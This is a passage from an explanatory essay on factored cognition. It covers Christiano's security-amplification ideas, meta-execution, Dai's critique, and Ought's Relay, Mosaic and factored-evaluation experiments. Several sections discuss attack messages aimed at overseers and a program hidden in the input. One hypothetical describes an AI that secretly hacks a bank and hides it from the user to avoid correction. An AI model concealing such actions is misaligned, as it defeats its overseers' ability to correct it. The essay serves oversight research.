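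To measure complexity, Christiano imagined choosing questions at random by some sensible, well-meaning method. If the method produces the question Q with probability µ(Q), then the complexity of Q is:

```
k(Q) = −log µ(Q)
```

Common questions are simpler than rare ones. Half of the time, the method picks a random question and then one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion that comes up under many different questions is therefore likely to be simple. For example, "When did [a] happen?" can help determine whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

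If every question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion gets at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it, because the method picks a subquestion half the time and chooses among 16. The subquestion is sure to be simpler than the question it came from if that question accounts for less than 1/32 of the total. It should therefore be general enough that someone who sees only the subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the question behind it. Christiano was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one, and expected somebody to find a better one.

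The simple questions must still be shown to be safe, and their small inputs help because people can test them. Christiano calculated that someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which would make the ten people's yearly output equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10^30 to contain none, but he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

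These numbers allow very short messages. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 two-word phrases and more than 10^30 eight-word phrases. Most random phrases are nonsense, so a set of 10^8 likely questions could include much longer ones. But such a set could not cover everything that fits into the 400-character workspaces Ought later considered for its experiments, which can hold more than 10^500 different strings of letters and spaces. Checking even 10^30 messages would take a billion people, each checking one a second, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

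### Meta-execution

In an ordinary tree, the worker at each node reads the question. If the question itself might be an attack, someone has to break it up before anyone reads it, and meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for doing so. Take the request "Read this book and tell me why x did y." The system stores it as nested pointers, down to single letters, and gives a worker a different question:

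```
What action should we take in context #1?

#1 = a question: first word #2, remaining words #3
#2 = a word: first letter #4, remaining letters #5
#4 = R
```

The worker sees only the top line. They can expand a pointer, create a new worker, send a question that contains pointers, or reply. They might ask what kind of request #1 is. The worker who gets that question might ask whether #2 is a verb, and so on until someone looks at a few letters. The replies travel back up until the top worker can name an action, such as asking another worker to list the events in the book that involve x. The system carries out this action, adds the result to the context and asks again what to do. When it needs a piece of text as output, it can ask for the first character, then for the text without its first character, and so on, so no worker has to see the whole text.

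Ought describes the step as replacing each action of a human worker with a tree of workers who decide on that action. Each application multiplies the number of actions, so if choosing one larger action takes 100 small ones, applying the step twice takes 10,000.

To show how this might help, Christiano described a worker who goes badly wrong whenever he sees the words "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, one worker might learn that the input says some person [x] lacks some property [y], another that [y] means performing an action [w], and a third that [w] is a card game. Between them the workers understand the sentence, but none of them sees the three words together. An attacker therefore has to get the workers to write the phrase to one another, which they can make harder by varying their wording at random. This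 wouldn't help with a phrase as common as "one more", which would come up without an attacker.

Arguments are harder to make safe in this way. If a worker finds a bad argument irresistible, reading it one word at a time doesn't solve the problem, because somebody eventually has to judge it. The judging would also have to be split up, with workers deciding how to establish whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without looking at all three. Christiano thought people could find at least slightly abstract ways to do this, and that experiments could show whether these methods worked any better than reading the argument and forming an opinion.

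The universality of tiny workers also creates a security problem. If the workers together can run any program, an attacker might get them to run one hidden in the input. No worker would see anything suspicious, since each would perform one harmless step. A commenter who raised this objection with Christiano added that small views may make such an attack harder to notice, so the whole system becomes less secure even though each worker becomes safer. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly could not achieve security amplification on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible.

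Trouble can also arise without an attacker. Christiano describes a group that first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but workers who answer the second are pursuing a description of the user's values that may be wrong, and they have no reason to let the user correct it. He later suggested asking instead what to do given that this description is the best guess about the user's values, because a worker who knows it is a guess has a reason to go back and ask. He had to explain this at some length because two readers who knew his work well had misunderstood the example. A worker who sees only the second question, with the values hidden behind a pointer, has much less information than those readers had.

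### The French sentence that nobody reads

Discussions of Christiano's approach distinguish high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth worker has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth worker may read only messages from a fixed, finite set and has to pass on everything else unread. The limit applies to both the original question and the answers to subquestions, because either could contain a harmful message.

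Because the set of possible messages is finite, someone could write down in advance how the worker responds to each and replace the worker with a table of those responses. Anyone who expects low-bandwidth workers to solve a problem must therefore believe that people could solve it by consulting a large enough table often enough. Christiano accepts this and argues that if tiny workers can in principle become arbitrarily capable together, the table would be a "core" for reasoning, and finding a small one would be an important result. He gave even odds that amplification, if it works well, would use a core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

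Seeing only a few words at a time keeps workers from using knowledge they can't explain. Christiano gives an example he credits to Wei Dai. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may translate well without being able to say how. They can use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing what comes to mind. If no worker may see the whole sentence, the knowledge goes unused and the translation gets worse. If the task is split further, the group may end up knowing no French at all and only suggest looking in a dictionary.

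A dictionary lists two meanings for *avocat*, "lawyer" and "avocado". A worker who sees only this word can ask whether another word in the sentence has to do with eating, and the answer will often show which meaning is right, but they have to know to ask. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai points out that people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. He expects low-bandwidth workers to take instructions too literally without realising it.

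Dai's main worry is that the same thing will happen to the workers' helpfulness. He thinks that to be helpful, a person forms a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the user's values and need to stay in control. Much of this is as hard to put into words as a translator's knowledge. If workers have to split a request into pieces before anyone can consider it as a whole, they may lose the judgement that was supposed to keep the system safe.

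Christiano accepts this loss for translation. He argues that the workers don't need to know French if they can learn to consult people who know it and books about it. They could gather what they find into a large store of knowledge that no single worker has to read. Dai doubts that this solves the problem for helpfulness. Outside experts are people too, so showing them long passages exposes them to the attacks the system was meant to avoid, while showing them only short passages loses the same knowledge again. He also asks what the tiny workers are for if all the understanding comes from outside, since an ordinary machine-learning system could learn from the same sources directly.

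In discussing helpfulness, Christiano separates incompetence from disloyalty. Dai imagines an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. It would be much worse if the AI hid the break-in because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He finds it much more plausible that a system could avoid this second kind of failure, since it takes a deliberate step, but avoiding it reliably is still only a goal of his scheme. His answer seems fair if the scheme can reach that goal and users can notice and correct mistakes in time, but they would have a lot of mistakes to catch if the workers misread half the requests.

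There is a little evidence that explicit steps can replace perception. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows before a judge who can't see it. One player says that it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at an angle, and so on until the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He concluded that the honest player wins quite easily, and that a tree of workers could probably classify pictures by going through the same claims in reverse. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and both players had seen the picture, so they knew to mention the ears, which workers in a tree would have to find among the pixels.

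Even a group that had such a procedure would find it hard to repair. A programmer whose translation software produces an odd sentence can notice the problem by reading it, then trace the mistake back through the steps. Low-bandwidth workers can't read the sentence, so they need another procedure to detect errors, and that one may have faults of its own.

Experiments that give people several minutes and let them read whole paragraphs test only high-bandwidth workers. If these workers can't solve a problem together, workers who see only a few words at a time won't solve it either, because a person who may read more can always choose to read less. If they succeed, researchers still have to show that each step can be split into smaller steps that require reading only a few words.

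## Ten minutes per programmer: the Relay experiment

Limiting workers' time is simpler than limiting what they can read, because it requires only a clock rather than special software. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety and had been reading Christiano's essays, suggested turning the idea into a game he called relay programming. The first player on a team receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will see. New players continue the chain until somebody solves the problem.

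Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The number 41063625 is a cube, and you can rearrange its digits to make two other cubes, 56623104 and 66430125. The puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris didn't know how to solve it. He expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but gave himself a 75 per cent chance of solving it in five hours.

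He imagined that the players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. Someone who saw three possible approaches might leave this list:

```
1. Look into approach A and report how promising it seems.
2. Look into approach B and report how promising it seems.
3. Look into approach C and report how promising it seems.
4. Compare the reports and try the best approach.
   If it fails, explain why and go back to the reports.
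```

Each player does the task at the top, removes it and adds any new tasks it led to. The player who looks into approach A doesn't need to know about B or C.

Shlegeris thought the overhead of splitting the work would depend on the length of the turns and the kind of task. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns seemed much easier than ten-minute ones. He guessed that building a web application's front end in ten-minute turns would take less than twice as long as usual, because the steps follow in an obvious order. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, without translation tools, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way.

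### Forty problems and four solutions

Ben Goldhaber ran the game, called Relay, at Ought from September to November 2018. The first player got a Project Euler problem, a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the document and the code. The chain ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the Project Euler website could check automatically.

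Players could use their ten minutes however they liked. They could read the original problem and everything earlier players had left, so time was their only limit. Relay was therefore a chain of calls to workers, without the tree of subquestions required by Ought's other program, Mosaic. Ought wanted to see how people would divide the work if nobody told them how.

A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought had published slightly lower totals in December 2018, with 98 users, 281 turns and about 47 hours, but the same 40 problems and four solutions. Some of the chains that failed came close:

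| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Wrong by one unit in the eighth decimal place |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved because of a bug in one line |

Goldhaber and his colleagues estimated that the problems would take one player between 20 and 90 minutes alone. The times for the solved problems ranged from 30 minutes in relay, against a solo estimate of 27, to 100 minutes, against an estimate of 60. Relay therefore took about 1.1 and 1.7 times as long in these two cases. These ratios are weak evidence that working in ten-minute turns adds fairly little time, because they come only from solved problems and the solo times are estimates. The other 36 problems have no finishing time, so an average would leave them out.

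Dividing all 48 hours by the four solutions gives 12 hours per solved problem, which is misleading in the other direction. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes of work. One person might have needed that long for many of the problems, so even a chain that lost nothing at each change of player could have run out of players before it finished.

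### When reading takes the whole turn

A chain can also run out of time while it still has players. For illustration, suppose each player adds notes that take 30 seconds to read, and nobody deletes anything.

| Player | Minutes spent reading | Minutes left to work | Total work by the chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 45 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 77.5 |
| 15 | 7 | 3 | 97.5 |
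| 20 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 105 |
| 21 | 10 | 0 | 105 |

The first 20 players spend 200 minutes in total, but only 105 of those minutes go into solving the problem, and further players add nothing. The players therefore can't solve a problem that needs two hours of work, even if every note is perfect. If each player also needs two minutes to understand the problem itself, progress stops after 16 players and 68 minutes of work.

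The result is a little better if players who have less time also write less. If notes always take a twentieth as long to read as the work took to do, nobody runs out of time completely, but each player gets less done than the one before, and their total work never exceeds 200 minutes.

Doubling turns from ten minutes to 20 would nearly quadruple the total working time, to 410 minutes, if each player's notes still took 30 seconds to read. Each player would have more time, and more players could contribute before reading the notes took up the whole turn. But people with twice the time would probably write more. If their notes took a minute to read, the total would be 210 minutes, twice as much as with ten-minute turns.

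One Relay player later gave an account that fits this model. Some problems were easy to pick up, but for others the player opened a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had already written down what to do next. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

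The model assumes that once people have caught up, they work as fast as anyone else in the time they have left. *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving* (Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan, 2018) found this in a computer game about inventing tools. A player might combine a stick, a sharpened stone and some string to make an axe, then use the axe to make other things. In 42 chains of four, students played one after another for 25 minutes each. Each student after the first inherited the recipes for all the tools their predecessor had made, but had to make the tools again before using them.

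On average, this took 8.2 of the 25 minutes. Students who inherited more tools took longer to remake them and discovered fewer new ones. In the remaining time, however, they found new tools at the same rate as students who had inherited fewer, about one every 5.6 minutes.

### The bug that 41 players left in place

The longest Relay chain spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task was to count the numbers below a certain size that are both. The players' program used ten marks, one per digit, to record which digits had appeared in each number. One line set the mark for the first digit to "False", as if that digit had not appeared, and nobody corrected it before the chain ended.

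A player who knew where the line was could have fixed it in seconds, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that. Finding a bug is hard to hand over as a small job because the person assigning it can't say which part of the program the next player needs to read.

A test could have made the job smaller. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210, so a player could have left the instruction "Check that the program finds exactly one ten-digit number." If the rest of the program was right, the test would have found none, because the 9 appears only at the start of that number. The next player would have known that the marks or the counting were wrong, and could have traced the number through the program.

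More recent experiments with language models suggest that code is especially hard to take over once something has gone wrong. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 repair tasks and had other agents continue. Agents that received only the half-changed code needed the most steps when the previous agent had already seen a test fail and begun to respond. They could see the changes, but not why the previous agent had made them or what had failed.

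Written notes from the predecessor reduced the median number of steps by 20 to 46 per cent, depending on the model and the form of the notes. A full log of the predecessor's actions reduced it by 57 to 59 per cent. Success rates improved less consistently. With the full log, the agent's starting text was a median of 87,000 characters long. A person would need about an hour to read that much, so a Relay player with ten minutes would have had to rely on notes.

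### Cleaner notes and smaller jobs

Relay players gradually found ways to make the next turn easier. In early rounds, some began marking their notes with square brackets and striking out parts that others could ignore. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing clear next steps. Ought recommended restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for each part, and keeping a task list that separated tasks ready to start from those still too vague.

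These habits require players to give up some of their own progress. A player who spends all ten minutes coding may get further than one who stops after six to explain their code, but may leave the next player with nothing they can use. Goldhaber later advised deciding first what each part of the work should return to whoever asked for it. In Shlegeris's puzzle about cubes, for example, a player could ask for a function that takes a number and returns its digits in sorted order. Two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their sorted digits match, but the person writing the function doesn't need to know that, or that the puzzle involves cubes.

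Readers and players also suggested giving some people only the job of organising the notes. If every fifth player in the illustrative model does this and always leaves notes that take two minutes to read, the next four players have 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 minutes to work, or 29 in total. This is less than the first five players have in an ordinary chain, but every later group of five also gets 29 minutes, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

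This calculation assumes that the organiser removes nothing later players will need, and whether that is realistic depends on what players have to pass on. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), ten chains of eight people played simple video games whose rules they didn't know. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. About 80 per cent of the editing consisted of additions, but the median message grew only from two sentences to six over eight players. The chains learned about as fast as people who played alone with unlimited lives. A few sentences were enough to explain what was dangerous and how to win, so they took hardly any time to read.

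Short notes worked less well in an experiment where agents often needed several lives to work out a rule. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested language-model agents on 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. A single agent played eight lives and kept its full history, while a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The chains learned about as much as the single agent had learned in four lives, or in fewer than four for two of the six models. The 300-character limit wasn't the main problem, because each world's designer had stated all its rules within it.

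Liu traced most of the loss to writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could also read the full record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss for the two strongest models, on the ten worlds where each had lost most. Asking the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. An agent couldn't pass on an observation if it had no way of knowing it would matter later, and the next agent never saw the original.

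Relay avoided some of this loss because players could leave everything in the document. But the document grew until nobody had time to read it, and someone who tidied it could leave out the one observation that explained a later failure. Rereading the full record before writing each note helped Liu's agents, but a person with ten minutes doesn't have time to do that.

Self-contained tasks avoid much of this reading. Aghayi and LaToza, in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, compared 14 developers who worked alone with 14 who worked in two groups of seven on very small tasks. Each task concerned a single function and came with a description of everything the developer needed to know. Developers in the groups made their first contribution after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. Each group member got less done per hour,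 by a factor of 1.3, and the quality of the code did not differ significantly.

This overhead is modest, but it excludes the work of designing the program and specifying its parts, which somebody had done in advance. The developers also stayed for four hours and completed many tasks, so they could learn from earlier ones. Relay players had to identify the parts themselves while working ten minutes at a time.

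### What a fair comparison would need

The low number of solutions in Relay is weak evidence against dividing work into ten-minute turns. Skill at Project Euler problems varies a lot, and Ought thought some of the players could not have solved them working alone. Players were mostly strangers and couldn't be sure the code they inherited was sound. They also needed several turns to learn that helping the next player mattered more than getting as far as possible themselves. But the 103 players averaged fewer than three turns each (288 in total), and many had even less practice because a small group did much of the work.

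All of this probably made the results worse. But Relay was also easier than factored cognition is meant to be, because everyone could see the whole problem. A chain that succeeds may depend on each player understanding the overall task.

Even a controlled comparison with people working alone would need some care, as Derex, Edmiston and colleagues found when they returned to the tool-making game in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. They compared chains of four people, each with 25 minutes, with individuals who played four 25-minute sessions on separate days. The individuals inherited their own recipes and, like members of a chain, had to remake their tools in every session. They still did much better than the chains. By the fourth session they needed 3.2 minutes to catch up, while the fourth person in a chain needed 8.7. In the chains, catching up grew from 20 per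 cent of a session after one change of player to 35 per cent after three.

People who worked alone for 50 minutes without a break, however, did no better than a chain that used the same total time. They tried fewer combinations in the second half, apparently because they were tired or bored. How much dividing the work hurts performance therefore depends on whether the chain is compared with someone who works straight through or someone who rests between sessions.

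Relay would have benefited from a test in which one person returned to the same problem for separate ten-minute turns, with only the notes and code from earlier turns. Comparing that person with an uninterrupted solver would have shown how much stopping and starting hurt performance, and comparing that person with a chain would have shown how much changing people did. Goldhaber ran neither comparison. By December 2018 Ought had begun trying Relay with regular teams to address problems with skill, trust and practice, but it later decided not to continue the project.

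## Ninety seconds or four hundred characters: Ought's Mosaic experiments

Relay players could all see the whole problem, but Mosaic, the web app for Ought's other 2018 experiments, showed each participant only one workspace at a time. After adding to it, the participant moved on to another, which might belong to a different problem.

Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version, which couldn't distribute work among several users. Ought planned to have a human manager hand out the tasks, but this was harder than expected. With eight people on 90-second turns, someone needs a new workspace about every 11 seconds. Zak Miller, a web developer, then added an automatic scheduler, which let Ought run its first group experiments.

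### What the software enforced

The scheduler never assigned two people to the same workspace at once, and it spread work evenly across the top-level questions. It also sent people back to a question only after its subquestions had been resolved. Otherwise, a participant might open a workspace before the answers had arrived and use up the workspace's time without them. This order also makes it less of a problem how to count waiting time, because the person who asked can work on something else.

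Mosaic gave each workspace a time budget. Participants spent it by working there, and could pass some of it on when they asked a subquestion. If a question started with 12 minutes, the first participant might spend one minute writing two subquestions and give each of them four minutes, leaving three minutes to read the answers and write a reply. The participants who received the subquestions could use their four minutes themselves or pass some on, so the original 12 minutes had to cover all the work in the tree.

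A shared budget like this limits the tree as a whole, but the first participant could still spend all 12 minutes answering the question alone. Ought generally allowed only 90 seconds in any one workspace, which is too little time for that.

Miller also added a bandwidth limit, which caps the number of characters that may enter and leave a workspace. The question and the answers to subquestions enter, and the subquestions and the final reply leave. If the limit on incoming text is 400 characters, a 100-character question leaves room for five 60-character answers or one 300-character answer. The limit therefore also restricts branching, because a worker gains nothing by asking a sixth subquestion if its answer won't fit.

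### Seven sessions on reading comprehension

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online in late 2018, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy and suggesting improvements to the app. In six sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. All but the last session had time limits.

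In the second session, the group worked on five questions, each with its own tree, while discussing problems in a chat. Over several sessions, participants also built up a document of advice on how to break up questions.

The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the one-hour limit and thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Questions that took a single person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition.

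It isn't clear whether this means total working time across participants or elapsed time. If it is working time, the tree needed about 12 times as much as one person. If it is elapsed time, and eight people split their time among five questions as in the second session, the factor is about 19. Both figures are rough and may be too low, since Ought gave one to two hours as a minimum and most of the trees never finished.

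In either case, the overhead was far greater than Ought's figures suggest for two of the problems solved in Relay. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but some of the difference probably comes from the structure. At every node in Mosaic, one person had to write a question that made sense by itself, another had to read and interpret it, and someone had to read the reply. A person working alone does none of this. One to two hours of work is 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds, each of which begins with reading.

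The sessions may also not have isolated the workers from one another well. Groups of seven to ten people shared 40 to 80 turns on each question, an average of four to 11 turns per person. Ought's description of the scheduler mentions nothing that would have kept people away from trees they had already worked on. With five questions in an hour, each participant had up to 12 minutes per question, longer than they would have needed to answer it alone. They could have pieced together much of a passage from memory, even though no single workspace showed it to them. Ought wanted a fairly permanent group so that people could get better at decomposing questions. But strict isolation on a tree of 40 turns requires 40 people, unless the software lets people return only to nodes they have already seen.

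A correct answer doesn't prove that the tree understood the passage, either. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (*Psychological Science*) reports that college students did well above chance on these questions without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also did better at this, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. It seems that people can often rule out some of the answers just by reading them. Even a group picking at random among four options would get at least one of five questions right about three times in four. A useful control would have been to give a single participant the question and the options for 90 seconds, with no passage and nobody to ask. If that person did nearly as well as the tree, the decomposition would have added little.

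The seven sessions can't be pooled as repetitions of one experiment. According to Stuhlmüller, the setup changed a great deal from week to week, and the sessions were meant to get good feedback on it rather than collect data on the main question. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and run the existing version on a larger scale. Ought did say that factored cognition itself seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It felt confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But they had needed practice on this particular kind of problem to get as far as they did, and Ought thought the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

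### Why Ought came to prefer a character limit

The main practical lesson from the sessions was "limit bandwidth, not time". The 90-second limit did force people to divide the questions, but it also made them frantic, and Ought suspected that this made the problem harder than it needed to be. Ought became more optimistic about limiting each workspace to taking in and sending out at most 400 characters, with no need to hurry.

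Some rough figures show how differently the two limits affect a worker. They assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute and a typing speed of 40.

| | 90 seconds | 400 characters in and 400 out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | About 2,000 characters, with no time left for anything else | 400 characters, which takes about 17 seconds |
| Writing | About 300 characters, with no time left for anything else | 400 characters |
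| Thinking | Whatever time is left after reading and writing | As long as the worker likes |

A participant who divides the 90 seconds equally between reading, thinking and typing can write only about 100 characters. That is enough for "Does the author approve of railways?" but not for the background that someone who hasn't seen the passage would need to answer it. Writing subquestions that other people can understand is therefore the hardest task under the time limit, and it is also the one a decomposition depends on most. The character limit allows about four times as much text, and the writer can revise it until it is clear.

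The character limit restricts reading much more than the time limit does. SAT passages at that time were 500 to 750 words long, or roughly 3,000 to 4,500 characters. In 90 seconds, a fast reader could skim a whole passage and get the gist. Under a 400-character limit, nobody sees more than about an eighth of even the shortest passage at once, so the group has to combine what different people have seen, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

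A character limit allows long thought about a short text. The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* has 117 characters. A participant with that sentence and no time limit could spend an hour deciding whether the narrator means it, drawing on everything they know about Jane Austen, and then reply "No". Whoever gets the reply can't see how the participant reached it, so the hour of thinking is no easier to check than if one person had done the whole task. The 90-second limit prevents this because it leaves participants little time for thinking that doesn't show up in what they write next.

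How much this matters depends on the task. In reading comprehension, the difficulty is spread across a text, so workers who each see only a small part of it have to cooperate. But a mathematical problem can be both hard and very short. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes fewer than 60 characters to state, so a 400-character limit would not stop a worker from thinking about it alone for years. For the textbook exercises that Ought had proposed as tests, a character limit can't replace a time limit. It would help somewhat if workers also had to consult the textbook, but a worker with enough time could still learn a lot of mathematics by reading 400 characters at a time.

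The choice of limit also affects which passages are hard. The College Board, which runs the SAT, later switched to much shorter passages. It compared the results of about 90,000 students who took both the old test in late 2023 and the new one in spring 2024, and did a second study with a different method. It concluded that passage length made no meaningful difference to how well students did. For a tree with a character limit, length would matter a great deal. A 40-word text and a question about it fit into a single 400-character workspace, so one worker can answer without help. A 750-word text needs at least 12 workspaces just to hold it, which could put a question that students find equally hard out of the tree's reach.

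Ought's preference for character limits rests on participants' experience, not on a measured comparison. Only the last session had no time limit, and Ought published no separate results for it. Ought mentioned 400 characters as an example of a reasonable limit but had not shown that 400 works better than 200 or 1,000. One could also keep both limits but allow more time, say 400 characters and ten minutes. Participants could then write a careful subquestion without spending an hour on one sentence. Mosaic had both kinds of limit, but Ought did not report trying this combination.

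### Oracles

A character limit makes the work calmer, but it doesn't make the trees of subquestions smaller. If a simple reading question needs an hour or two, a difficult one might need weeks, and much of the work will be routine. Often, people could obviously answer a subquestion by splitting it further, so an experimenter learns little by watching them do it.

Ought therefore introduced oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. Oracles directly answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition can work. The other participants work on the rest within their usual limits.

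Suppose the group must determine whether the author of a passage approves of railways, and someone asks four subquestions that would each take 15 minutes of work. Three ask which sentences in a certain paragraph mention railways. These are easy to break up by checking one sentence at a time, and an oracle who has read the passage can answer all three in a minute or two. The fourth asks whether a particular remark is ironic, and it goes to the limited participants. The work then takes a little over 15 minutes instead of an hour, and nearly all of that time is spent on the question where decomposition might fail.

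If the group now gets the right answer, it has shown that limited workers can solve the problem, provided that other limited workers could have answered the oracle's subquestions. This condition can fail even when each subquestion looks easy. If the oracle has answered 20 subquestions, and limited workers would get each one right 95 per cent of the time, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

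Oracles can also answer badly written subquestions. "Does he say why in the second part?" means nothing to a worker who sees only those words, but an oracle knows the passage and can guess who "he" is. The tree then succeeds even though a participant failed to write a question that someone without the background could understand, which is the skill the experiment is about. In the worst case, a participant asks which of the four options is correct and the oracle answers the whole SAT question alone. Having the oracle reject any subquestion that isn't clear without the background could prevent some of this, but it is hard for someone who knows the background to judge what a person without it would understand.

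Failures are easier to interpret. If the group gets the wrong answer when the oracle has answered every subquestion correctly, the limited participants must have made the mistake, either in how they divided the question or in how they used the replies. Replacing the oracle with a large tree of limited workers would not have helped, because such a tree could at best return the same correct answers. Experiments with oracles can therefore give fairly strong evidence against a particular decomposition, but only conditional evidence for it.

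The results also depend on who chooses the subquestions the oracle answers. Someone who already believes in decomposition will think many subquestions are obviously decomposable, and may give the oracle the ones that would have caused trouble. One check would be to have limited workers also answer a random sample of the oracle's subquestions. Ought later described a tougher version, in which an adversary chooses which subtrees to expand and wins by finding one where decomposition fails. Ought noted that this is close to decomposing the evaluation of answers, and in March 2019 it switched to experiments of that kind.

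### Unused time and voluntary restraint

The limits in Mosaic left some decisions to the participants. Say you have four minutes for a subquestion and reach a passable answer after two. You can use the remaining time to improve it, or return that time for someone else to use. You can't tell which is better from inside the workspace, because you don't know what the other subquestions are or whether they are going badly. The person who asked you knows a little more, but had to divide up the time before seeing any answers.

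Ought gave this as an example of why participants need shared norms. They wrote down various proposals, but by December 2018 they had not settled on rules that everyone endorsed and followed. This makes the results harder to interpret, because two trees with the same budget can contain very different amounts of work if some people always use their full allowance and others return whatever they don't need. A report would have to give both the time people were allowed and the time they spent.

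With a character limit, workers have nothing to return, because characters one worker leaves unused don't help another. But participants have to decide how long to think. If one of them spends 20 minutes on a short workspace, every question above it in the tree has to wait, because the scheduler resolves subquestions first. In a one-hour session, a few such delays could keep the tree from being finished, so a group without a time limit still needs some agreement about time.

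In its early internal trials, Ought had relied on participants' restraint for much more than this, asking them not to use all the available time or open too many pointers. It then switched to what it called "no holds barred", which let participants do anything Mosaic allowed to solve the overall question. Ought said this made taking part simpler. Someone who has to solve a problem while holding back must keep guessing how much effort is too much.

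The change also makes the results easier to trust. When restraint is voluntary, one participant may open two pointers and another ten, and nobody knows which limit the result reflects. A tree may fail because people were too scrupulous, or succeed because someone bent the rules without noticing. When the software enforces the limits, everyone can try as hard as possible, and if they find a way around the decomposition, the experimenter can look at what they did and tighten the limit.

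Some ways around the character limit would be difficult to prevent. People who work together for weeks will develop abbreviations, and a practised team might fit into 400 characters what a new one needs 800 to say. This is partly a real improvement in communication, but it also effectively loosens the limit. If such a team did better in its seventh session than in its first, either its abbreviations or its strategies might have helped. To find out which, Ought would have had to give the same questions to newcomers who had learned the abbreviations but not the strategies.

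## Judges who may read a few hundred characters: factored evaluation

Participants in the Mosaic sessions had to produce an answer together, and even simple questions needed large trees. In March 2019 Ought changed the task so that experts who had read the whole text supplied the answers, and people with a tight limit on reading decided which answer was better. Ought calls the old approach factored generation and the new one factored evaluation. For example, a participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation only has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that question.

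Ought had other reasons for the change besides the size of the trees. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding the answer from small steps, provided someone can tell that it is good. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking is somewhat harder in the reading task, because the answer doesn't contain everything needed to check it, as a completed Sudoku does. An answer about a music review can be checked only against the review, which the judge isn't allowed to read, so the experts have to supply evidence as well as answers.

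Ought was also thinking about how to train models. Demonstrations show a model what to imitate, but not how bad each departure from them is. A model that leaves out one noun and a model that lists only verbs both fail to match the demonstration, and ranking the first above the second requires a further standard, which a judge provides by choosing between two answers. The *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises research in the field, describes a related worry that training a model purely to imitate does not particularly encourage it to fail gracefully when it can't imitate perfectly. Ought expected finished systems to combine generation and evaluation.

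### Six questions and 650 characters

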